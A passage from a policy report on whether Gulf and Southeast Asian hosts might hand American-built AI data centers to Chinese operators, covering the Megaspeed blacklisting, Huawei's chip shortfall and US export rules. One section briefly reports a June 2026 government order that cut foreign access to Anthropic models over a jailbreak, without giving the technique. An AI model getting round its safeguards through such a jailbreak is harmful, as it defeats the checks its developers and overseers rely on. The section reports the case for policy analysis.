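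On November 23, hours after his return, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, on the Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive American technology. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). That wording is not a finding that a diversion took place. BIS will normally refuse license applications for the seven companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule.

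DayOne, a data center company that rented 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix in Malaysia, responded one day later. On November 24, it started telling its lenders that it would end the relationship within 90 days. A longer version of the story, *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), attributes the hurry to DayOne's plan to raise billions of dollars by selling shares in the United States. That sale is on hold, and people familiar with the matter said DayOne would have to cut every link to Megaspeed before investors would consider it again.

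DayOne was once the international affiliate of GDS, a Chinese data center operator, but that did not make it more willing to keep the tenant. It had since brought in foreign investors such as SoftBank's Vision Fund and the American financier Ken Griffin, and it planned to list its shares in the United States, so it had a great deal to lose by ignoring the US government.

Another landlord had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings nine months earlier. Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital owns, did so in February 2026, after the American investigation began but before any blacklisting. American banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian site then tightened the wording of their loan documents to limit their legal risk. Banks had been less careful in 2025, when JPMorgan and Citigroup lent $2.8 billion to a data center operator that did business with Megaspeed,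 according to The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*.

Landlords and lenders therefore acted quickly once they could see a specific penalty, but they often did not act on general suspicion alone. Singapore's police announced an investigation of Megaspeed in October 2025, and DayOne was still renting to Megaspeed's subsidiary 13 months later.

The affair also gives some evidence of how host governments behave. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' "unilateral export controls", yet its officers joined the BIS inspection and its police opened a case under Singaporean law. Indonesian police carried out a raid at Washington's request, and Malaysia planned to alert data centers to the blacklisted companies. None of these governments is known to have protected Megaspeed. But the company was private and had few local defenders, and a government might behave differently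 over a national project it had invested in.

### Chinese models on American-owned machines

Chinese models have an easier route to American machines, through inference providers, which are companies that run models and sell access to them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) describes how American-owned data centers rent capacity to these providers, some of which offer Chinese models to users around the world. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon through its Bedrock service, offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Nvidia also publishes resources that help companies run several Chinese models on its chips.

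DeepSeek's models can run without a Chinese operator because they are open-weight. The company needs no account on the machines that run them, cannot see what users type unless the hosting provider shares it, and cannot switch the service off.

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick see a contradiction in American policy. The US government wants the world to use American chips and models, but exporting more chips gives Chinese models more places to run. Chinese companies cannot get enough advanced chips at home to serve large numbers of foreign users, so American hardware makes up the shortfall. The three researchers argue that this increases China's influence and brings its developers revenue. For open-weight models, the claim about revenue is probably weaker than the one about influence, because a provider can often run a downloaded copy without paying the developer.

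The figure of 16 providers shows that Chinese models are easy to get, but not how many people use them. Because it is based on where companies are headquartered, it also does not show how much of the work of running these models takes place in the Gulf or Southeast Asia rather than in the United States.

A host country therefore has little reason to replace an American operator just to get Chinese models. This could change if Washington or the cloud companies banned Chinese models from American-run machines, because the host would then have to choose between the operator and the models.

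### Would a tenant want to become the operator?

In the Malaysian cases, no Chinese company is known to have taken over running the computers from an American one. Bridge comes closest because its owner, Bain, is American, but Bridge was the landlord, and Megaspeed brought its own machines. A data center building can also change owners without affecting who runs the computers inside. The Straits Times' *Canada's La Caisse in talks for stake* (2026) reports that Bain is selling at least 40% of Bridge and is in talks with La Caisse, a Canadian pension investor.

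Megaspeed's rise suggests that a new company can become an operator quickly. It had no revenue in 2023 and was selling access to advanced Nvidia systems a year later. But it was an official Nvidia partner at the time, and a Chinese company that took over a site against Washington's wishes could not expect the same help from Nvidia.

DayOne's decision shows that a landlord can remove an operator in about three months. But Speedmatrix presumably owns the chips, so DayOne would be left with empty space, much as Google's landlord at Elmina would be if Google moved out.

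State-backed sites in the Gulf are also less exposed to the pressure that worked on DayOne and Bridge, which both depended on outside investors or American banks. A sovereign wealth fund can pay for a data center itself and doesn't need to sell shares in New York, though it may still want more American chips.

The November rule requires a license for large rentals to Chinese companies, which could make them more interested in running sites themselves. But taking over a site would not avoid the rule, because it also applies when the use of the chips changes after delivery. A Chinese company would benefit only if the host were willing to defy the US government, and the landlords in Malaysia that dropped Megaspeed were unwilling to do so.

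## Why would a host country switch, and what could China supply?

The Malaysian landlords dropped Megaspeed because they depended on investors and lenders who feared American penalties. A government has more at stake than a landlord and may want things that an American operator won't give it, such as a lower price or freedom from American rules. But most of these are reasons to prefer a local operator, or several competing suppliers, to a Chinese operator.

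### What a host might gain

Price is the simplest motive. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, former Commerce Department official Emily Weinstein says China can often offer AI models and the infrastructure beneath them free or at much lower cost, though she gave no figures. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) adds that Chinese companies increasingly offer complete, affordable systems in poorer countries, where American firms expect low returns. Price therefore matters most where American companies have built little. It is a weaker motive in wealthy Abu Dhabi, and weaker still once a site is finished, because a Chinese operator could then undercut only the running costs.

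Many governments also worry about depending on Washington. Chavez, a technology policy researcher who once worked at Google, counted nearly 130 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in more than 50 countries in January 2026, up from about 40 in roughly 30 countries in 2024. He attributes much of this growth to unease about American policy. The Trump administration offers partners control over how they set up and use American systems, but it has not offered them guaranteed access to the best American technology or a right to keep a system running if the supplier leaves.

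Chavez thinks a host can best protect itself against American demands for its data by giving its most sensitive work to an operator under domestic control. A Chinese operator would be a poor substitute, since Beijing can make similar demands.

A host may also want bargaining power. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, lists cheap energy, critical minerals, a large market and valuable local data as possible sources of leverage. It warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere. If so, a host would gain more from threatening to switch than from switching.

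Egypt shows how a Chinese offer can help a host country attract an American one. In August 2026 a tender document revealed that Huawei had bid to build the government's AI data centers. Before Egypt had signed anything with Huawei, the US State Department began putting together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo on September 1 and agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI, but the headline of Lee (2026) was *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*.

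Finally, a host country might switch because it dislikes restrictions on how it can use American technology. Egypt wanted its data centers for the military, surveillance and other government work, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*. Some American companies restrict such work. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The State Department still wanted American companies to bid in Egypt, so it apparently did not think the planned uses ruled them out.

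American rules about who may use a data center can also cost the host country money. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the November 2026 BIS rule on remote access threatens Malaysian projects that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. A host that loses those customers has a commercial reason to resent the rule, whatever its view of China.

### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

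Until June 2026, the risk that Washington would cut off access to AI was mostly hypothetical. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality on shared cloud systems. Its less powerful models stayed available.

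The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

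The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by the next day. Anthropic promised to let federal reviewers test its frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The company also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks.

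American allies got no special treatment. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. The EU's cybersecurity agency had been negotiating for access to Mythos only days before the order. A European Commission spokesman said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and called the affair another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

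The G7 leaders met in France the following week. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that Washington took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but he called its reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked the United States to share its best AI and promised more money for the French industry in case it didn't. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington. Officials also discussed giving "trusted partners" broader access to advanced models (The National, 2026).

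India sought assurance against a technology cutoff at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said the Americans had assured him that they would not cut off technology once they had provided it (Seth, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026). India's government also began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control to reduce the effect of future restrictions (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). Japan began offering its own technology to India, Malaysia and others as an alternative to American and Chinese AI (South China Morning Post, *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly*, 2026).

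None of these governments is known to have responded by seeking a Chinese operator. They had good reason not to, because a Chinese operator could not have restored access to Fable 5. The order was based on users' nationality, not the machines' location, so Emirati users would have lost the model even if it had been running in Abu Dhabi. American developers would also probably withdraw their models permanently from a site that a Chinese company ran. A host that fears another cutoff can protect itself more easily by keeping a copy of an open-weight model.

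The affair may still make a switch more likely in the long run, because American promises are now less credible. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that it was "too early to tell" how such decisions would affect his country's goal of "strategic autonomy". Five months later, BIS changed the terms again with its remote access rule, which, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), tightened restrictions on Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

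### What a host would lose

The largest loss would probably be future deliveries of American chips. The machines at a site would keep working for a while after a switch, but Nvidia releases a faster generation every year or two, and a host that can't buy the new chips falls behind. This matters especially in the Gulf, where most of the planned capacity hasn't been built. Only 4% of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus is in place, so the UAE would risk losing the remaining 96% if it changed operators now.

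A host would also lose American customers. OpenAI is meant to be both an operator and the main customer of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, so removing it would leave the new operator with a great deal of unsold computing power. Chinese companies might want to buy it, but they would risk American penalties of their own.

Security ties with the United States matter more to some hosts than to others. The UAE's ties have already helped it win easier access to chips, and it would give up a great deal if it damaged those ties to get cheaper cloud services.

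Malaysia has a large industry to protect, though it has no comparable military bargain. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, investors put 123.5 billion ringgit, or about $30 billion, into data centers and cloud computing there, Mustaffa reported. Lenders and investors began to reassess their risks after the November rule, and the Malaysian government told data centers to comply with it. Malaysia had more reason than most countries to object, because Chinese customers were a large source of business.

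### Which parts of a data center can China supply?

Chips are the weakest part of what China could offer. Its best-documented large AI site is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. The site is one of China's largest AI data centers, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

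One American license for G42 covers 35,000 GB300s, each with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. Together they equal about 88,000 H100s, slightly more than the whole of Horinger. Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, whereas Humain's planned Nvidia capacity would use about 1.2 if its chips were GB300s.

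Huawei can't easily make more AI chips because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Nvidia would therefore produce roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Chinese AI companies would want most of what Huawei produces.

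Software is a second weakness. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. A foreign technology ministry with fewer engineers would presumably find Huawei's chips even harder to use.

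These limits don't prevent small exports. Huawei's Egyptian bid was for 1,408 of its newest Ascend 950 chips to train models and 600 chips of the same or an older type to run them. Construction would take a year. Together, the chips are equivalent to only a few hundred of Nvidia's best, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026). Huawei had spent more than a year trying and failing to sell Ascend chips for AI data centers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

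Malaysia's government was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project, which the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia would manage. If it chose them, it would be the first foreign government known to have picked Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. As of September 8, no supplier decision was public (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*).

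Malaysia is considering Huawei chips for a government AI project, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A person familiar with the government's discussions said it saw the choice as purely commercial, although American officials had warned countries in 2025 not to buy this hardware. The project is a new system for the government's own data, so it would leave the American-run sites in Malaysia as they are.

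China is stronger in cloud operation. Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have large cloud businesses at home and some experience abroad, although outside China they operate only about 1% of the investment value in Richardson and colleagues' dataset. Huawei wants to expand, and its cloud division is considering installing Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Alibaba and ByteDance also have experience using large numbers of Nvidia chips, which they have rented in Southeast Asia.

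There is less evidence that China would supply capital. Weinstein's remark about free or cheap infrastructure suggests that Chinese companies or state banks would pay part of the cost, but she named no loan. Such financing would hardly matter to a rich Gulf state but might matter much more to a poorer host, especially since the Stanford FSI memo finds that the American government's lending agencies are difficult to use effectively for AI exports.

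AI models are the strongest part of what China could supply. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. A tax office may not notice a three-month lag, but a cyber-defense agency might care a great deal about a six-month lag. The Stanford memo similarly distinguishes work that needs the best available AI from work for which "good enough" AI will do.

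Good Chinese models make it less painful for a host to lose American ones, though it doesn't need a Chinese operator to run them.

### Running a site that is already full of American chips

China's chip shortage is a serious obstacle to building a new site but only a small one to taking over an existing site. Suppose G42 has installed all 35,000 of its licensed GB300s. China would have to send abroad more computing power than it has at Horinger to build an equivalent data center. A Chinese company taking over the Abu Dhabi site would need engineers, its own control plane and models to run, but no Chinese chips on the first day. It would need new chips only to replace broken ones or to expand, and it could perhaps put off both for some time.

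The shortage also makes such a site more attractive to a Chinese company. An extra 35,000 GB300s would mean little to a large American cloud company but a great deal to a Chinese developer that can't buy them. A Chinese company might therefore offer the host generous terms, such as a large share of the rental income. No Chinese company is publicly known to have made such an offer.

The host, by contrast, already has the chips and cares more about later expansion. Because of the shortage, a Chinese partner could not supply the later phases of a five-gigawatt campus at anything near the planned size. A host that still wants to grow would therefore be choosing the partner that can supply less, though this might not matter to one that has finished growing.

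The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that Washington could ease the shortage by allowing chip exports to China. If the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It could then build data centers around the world that compete with American ones.

### A simple example of the host's choice

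A calculation with invented numbers shows how these gains and losses interact. Suppose a host looks five years ahead and makes four assumptions:

- A Chinese operator would bring it an extra $300 million a year through lower fees and more customers, or $1.5 billion in total.
- New American chips would be worth $3 billion to it over those years, after subtracting their price and the value of any Chinese chips it could get instead.
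- If it switches, there is an 80% chance that Washington will stop deliveries and impose penalties worth $500 million.
- If it doesn't switch, there is still a 10% chance that Washington will stop deliveries for its own reasons.

Switching raises the chance of losing $3 billion of new chips from 10% to 80%, which adds an expected cost of $2.1 billion. Penalties add an expected $400 million (80% of $500 million). By switching, the host would gain $1.5 billion and lose $2.5 billion, leaving it $1 billion worse off.

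The table changes one assumption at a time. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Gain | Expected loss of new chips | Expected penalties | Net result of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Yearly gain is $450 million | 2.25 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −0.25 |
| No penalties | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| New chips are worth only $1 billion | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
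| Washington has a 50% chance of stopping deliveries even if the host stays | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

In this example, the host's choice depends on the value of future American chips. The host should switch if they are worth less than about $1.6 billion, and it should stay, even without penalties, if they are worth $3 billion. A yearly gain of more than $500 million would also favor switching, but gains are likely to shrink as the old chips age.

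In this example, an unreliable US government has nearly the same effect as worthless chips. A host that expects to lose deliveries whatever it does has little to gain from loyalty. An episode like the one in June could therefore encourage a switch, even though a Chinese operator would not have protected anyone from it.

The calculation leaves out military protection, which any Gulf state would value at more than a few hundred million dollars. It also treats the host as a single decision-maker, although a ministry that wants surveillance tools may disagree with a sovereign wealth fund that wants American customers. Still, it suggests that the temptation to switch is weakest early in a building program and grows as the program nears the size the host wants. Most of the Gulf sites are still at the early stage.

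### Should American terms be strict?

Some American experts fear that Washington is pushing countries toward China. On a panel held after the June order and covered by Axios, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, said that much of the world would "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open-weight models to the best American ones. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said on the same panel that the AI industry was "frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy, and he worried that China was moving quickly.

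Their best argument is about predictability more than strictness. A host can plan around a demanding rule it knows about before it builds, but not around an order that arrives on a Friday evening and takes effect at once. In the example, a sudden order raises the chance that a loyal host will lose deliveries anyway, which makes loyalty worth less.

Chavez suggests giving partners clearer promises, with rules on when Washington may suspend service and practical rights to switch suppliers. The rules would make staying with an American supplier more attractive. The switching rights are riskier, because a host that can keep its data center running without the American company can also hand it to a Chinese one. Chavez would presumably answer that without such rights, hosts won't sign at all or will keep building alternatives until they no longer need American suppliers.

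Others think that China's chip shortage lets Washington insist on strict terms. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei could not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold. The Council uses this to defend controls on sales to China, but it is also a reason to demand more of host countries, since they have nowhere else to buy chips in large numbers. The shortage would make it easier to impose the safeguards that the America First Policy Institute and Winter-Levy and Tawil want.

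The estimates of Huawei's output support this side if a host wants a lot of new chips. But the shortage gives Washington less leverage over a host that wants only a few thousand, as Egypt did, or already has all the American chips it needs. It also gives Washington little control over models, which anyone can copy.

A third group would keep the most important computing power in the United States, where no foreign government could hand it over. Amodei's caution about very large sites abroad and Pilz's warning about lost American influence both support this approach. Companies could still run models abroad while training the best ones at home.

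Sharaf disagrees, and told Axios that the United States needs its technology deployed around the world to maintain its economic weight and even its national security. Many governments also concluded in June that they can use American AI only as long as Washington allows it. Keeping the best computing power at home would confirm this, and some of them might then invest in alternatives sooner. But the third group can accept this drawback, because a country that builds a modest data center with Chinese chips is much less dangerous than one that hands over a huge site full of American ones.

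Malaysia's behavior in 2026 partly supports each of the first two arguments. It considered Huawei chips for a national project despite American warnings, which suggests that strict terms don't keep Chinese suppliers out of small government systems. Two months later it told its data centers to obey a strict new American rule, even though some of them would lose customers. Its data center industry is many times the size of the national project and relies on American chips that Huawei can't replace.

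## Does American export law forbid the switch?

A Chinese company would probably need an American license to take over the chips at an American-built data center, and the US government would probably refuse. But American officials can do little about machines that are already abroad. They can mainly threaten people who want something else from the United States, so the law is more likely to stop a cautious company than a determined government.

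### How American law covers a chip abroad

The main body of law is the Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers. If an Emirati company sends its Nvidia chips to Saudi Arabia, that is a re-export. If it passes them to another company in Abu Dhabi, that is an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Either step can require the Emirati company to get an American license, even if it has no office in the United States.

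Many of these chips are made abroad. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and a server maker may ship them to the Gulf without their ever entering the United States. Washington claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip meets this test because chip designers use American software and chip factories use American machines. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of the version of the foreign direct product rule that covers AI chips.

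BIS applies similar reasoning to Huawei's chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them. BIS might therefore consider a host to be breaking the law even if it replaced all its Nvidia chips with Ascends.

Many of the rules apply only if a party has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such a use or user is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by declining to ask who will run a site.

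### Companies with headquarters in China

In 2022, American chip controls depended mostly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could try to buy them through a subsidiary in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route. Since November 17, 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. The requirement also covers companies from Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo.

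The status of this requirement later became unclear. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that absorbed parts of the earlier rules. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, and some companies wondered whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Trump officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A Chinese company that bought chips while the requirement's status was unclear might have an argument in its defense, but a company that took over a site now would not.

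The headquarters requirement applies to any quantity. The UAE's license-free access to chips doesn't remove it, because that access doesn't extend to Chinese companies.

### When is a new operator a new user?

A Chinese company that buys or leases the chips in Abu Dhabi becomes their end user, so it needs a license for the in-country transfer.

The harder case is a host that keeps the chips and hires a Chinese company to run them. The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. If the Chinese company sells computing time under its own name, opens accounts and keeps part of the revenue, BIS would have a good argument that it is the end user, because it is using the chips in its business. The argument is weaker if the host's company signs up the customers and pays the Chinese company a fixed fee for maintenance. The Chinese company would then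 look more like a contractor, although its engineers might have the same passwords as in the first arrangement.

Conditions in the original export license could forbid the switch. For example, the reported ban on Chinese companies' staff at Microsoft's site in the UAE would prevent a Chinese contractor from even maintaining the chips it covers.

If a Chinese group buys all the shares in a Malaysian company that owns and runs a data center, the chips keep the same owner and user on paper, so the buyer could argue that there has been no transfer. But because the Malaysian company now has a Chinese parent, it needs a license for every advanced chip it receives, including replacements. BIS could also argue that the end use has changed, since the data center now supplies computing power to a Chinese-owned company. That last argument is an inference from the wording of the rules, and a court might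 not accept it.

A smaller stake would be harder to stop, because a Chinese investor with 40% of the shares may not be the company's ultimate parent. In September 2025, BIS tried to address a related problem with its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule would matter if the buyer were Huawei, which has been on the list since 2019. But about six weeks later, Washington suspended the rule until November 9, 2026. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

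### The rule of November 2026

The earlier freedom to rent chips abroad dated from 2009, when BIS stated that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, a position it repeated in 2014. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule narrows that position but does not entirely reverse it.

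The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It regulates the chips and what a data center does with them, although some summaries say that it treats remote access as an export. Its central provision, section 744.24, requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) applies this requirement to data centers "wherever located". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the rule as covering data centers in the embargoed countries themselves. If that were right, the rule would hardly affect the Gulf or Malaysia.

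The part of the rule that matters most for a change of operator covers chips already in place. If a data center imports chips for local customers and starts serving Chinese companies years later, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get a license. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. The usual exception for foreign products with little American content doesn't apply, so a company can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

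This provision would cover most versions of the switch. A Chinese operator would presumably want computing power for itself or its Chinese customers, and the site would then need a license even if the host could show that the operator was only a contractor. The remaining gap is the case in which a Chinese company runs a site only for local ministries and takes no computing power for itself. BIS might argue that administrator rights give the company indirect access to the whole cluster, but the company could reply that it is not using the cluster for its own work.

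The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows each user. BIS considers them less dangerous than other AI systems. But the same chips can often train a language model. ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations, rents many chips in Southeast Asia. A host that wanted to help a Chinese operator could describe much of the site's work as recommendation, and BIS would need the site's records to prove otherwise.

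Data centers that served large Chinese customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS expects to punish them mainly by withholding later chips.

### How many chips does the threshold allow?

Computing power counts as significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 H100s.

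For a newer chip, TPP depends on the bit length. The GB300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which companies use mainly to run finished models. BIS uses the bit length that gives the highest TPP. It also uses speeds for "dense" data rather than the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for data with many zeros.

| Chip and bit length | Trillions of operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
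|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 15,800 | 760 |
| GB300, 16-bit | 2,500 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300, 4-bit | 15,000 | 60,000 | 200 |

The limit is therefore about 200 GB300s, or fewer than three of the 72-chip modules that Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered. The subsidiary probably bought roughly 18,000 GB300s for Alibaba, about 90 times the limit. G42's license covers 35,000, or 175 times the limit, so a site of that size could give Chinese customers less than 1% of its chips without a license.

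A few hundred chips can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower connections. A company with 760 H100s could do that much computing in about five months. That many chips are far too few to train a leading model in 2026, but they're enough to adapt an existing model or serve one to many users.

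BIS adds up the computing power at linked data centers, which are sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the limit by keeping 190 GB300s in each of ten connected buildings. An operator can still try to keep the buildings separate, but that would seriously hamper training, which needs thousands of chips working together. It would hamper inference less, because a company can divide that work among independent sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

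### Five countries with extra restrictions

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries have a higher risk of diversion, and it can add others to the list. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

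The exemption gives American operators an advantage in Malaysia. Google can bring chips to Elmina without this license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption also makes a handover harder. If Google left and sold its machines to a Malaysian company, the sale would need a license even with no Chinese company involved, because the buyer would not qualify for the exemption. The exemption doesn't let Google rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, because section 744.24 applies separately.

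BIS's new rule loosens the law on AI models by removing the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Under that control, companies would have needed a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. American developers can now more easily keep copies of their weights in the Gulf, where a new operator might find them. Washington can still act against particular models, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

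### Applying the law to the four changes

| Change | Is an American license needed? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| New Chinese tenant | Yes, above 12 million TPP, unless the tenant uses the chips for commercial recommendations | Whether separate sites count as linked |
| Chinese model on unchanged machines | Usually not, if a non-Chinese company runs the model | Whether the Chinese developer also gets computing power |
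| Change of operator | Probably, if the Chinese company uses the chips in its own business, whatever their number | Whether a hired contractor is an end user |
| State takeover | Usually in Malaysia and the other four added countries; perhaps not in the UAE if the government or G42 takes over | Conditions attached to the original licenses |

The Emirati government and G42 can now receive advanced chips without a license, so they might also be able to take over an American company's chips without breaking export law. They would break it only if they later brought in a Chinese operator. The UAE could therefore take control of the chips before Washington had a clear export violation to cite, although the American owner would have other legal complaints.

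BIS can also approve applications under section 744.24, which it reviews case by case, so a future administration could license large Chinese customers. A Chinese company that applied to become the end user of a whole site would find approval much harder to get, because the headquarters requirement exists to prevent such an arrangement.

### Why does Washington allow some sales to China itself?

Since January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been willing to consider some sales of AI chips to China that it normally refused before. It decides applications individually if the seller can show that American customers have enough supply, that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips, and that the buyer will prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also limits sales to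 China to 50% of the volume the seller ships to American customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of an eligible chip. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

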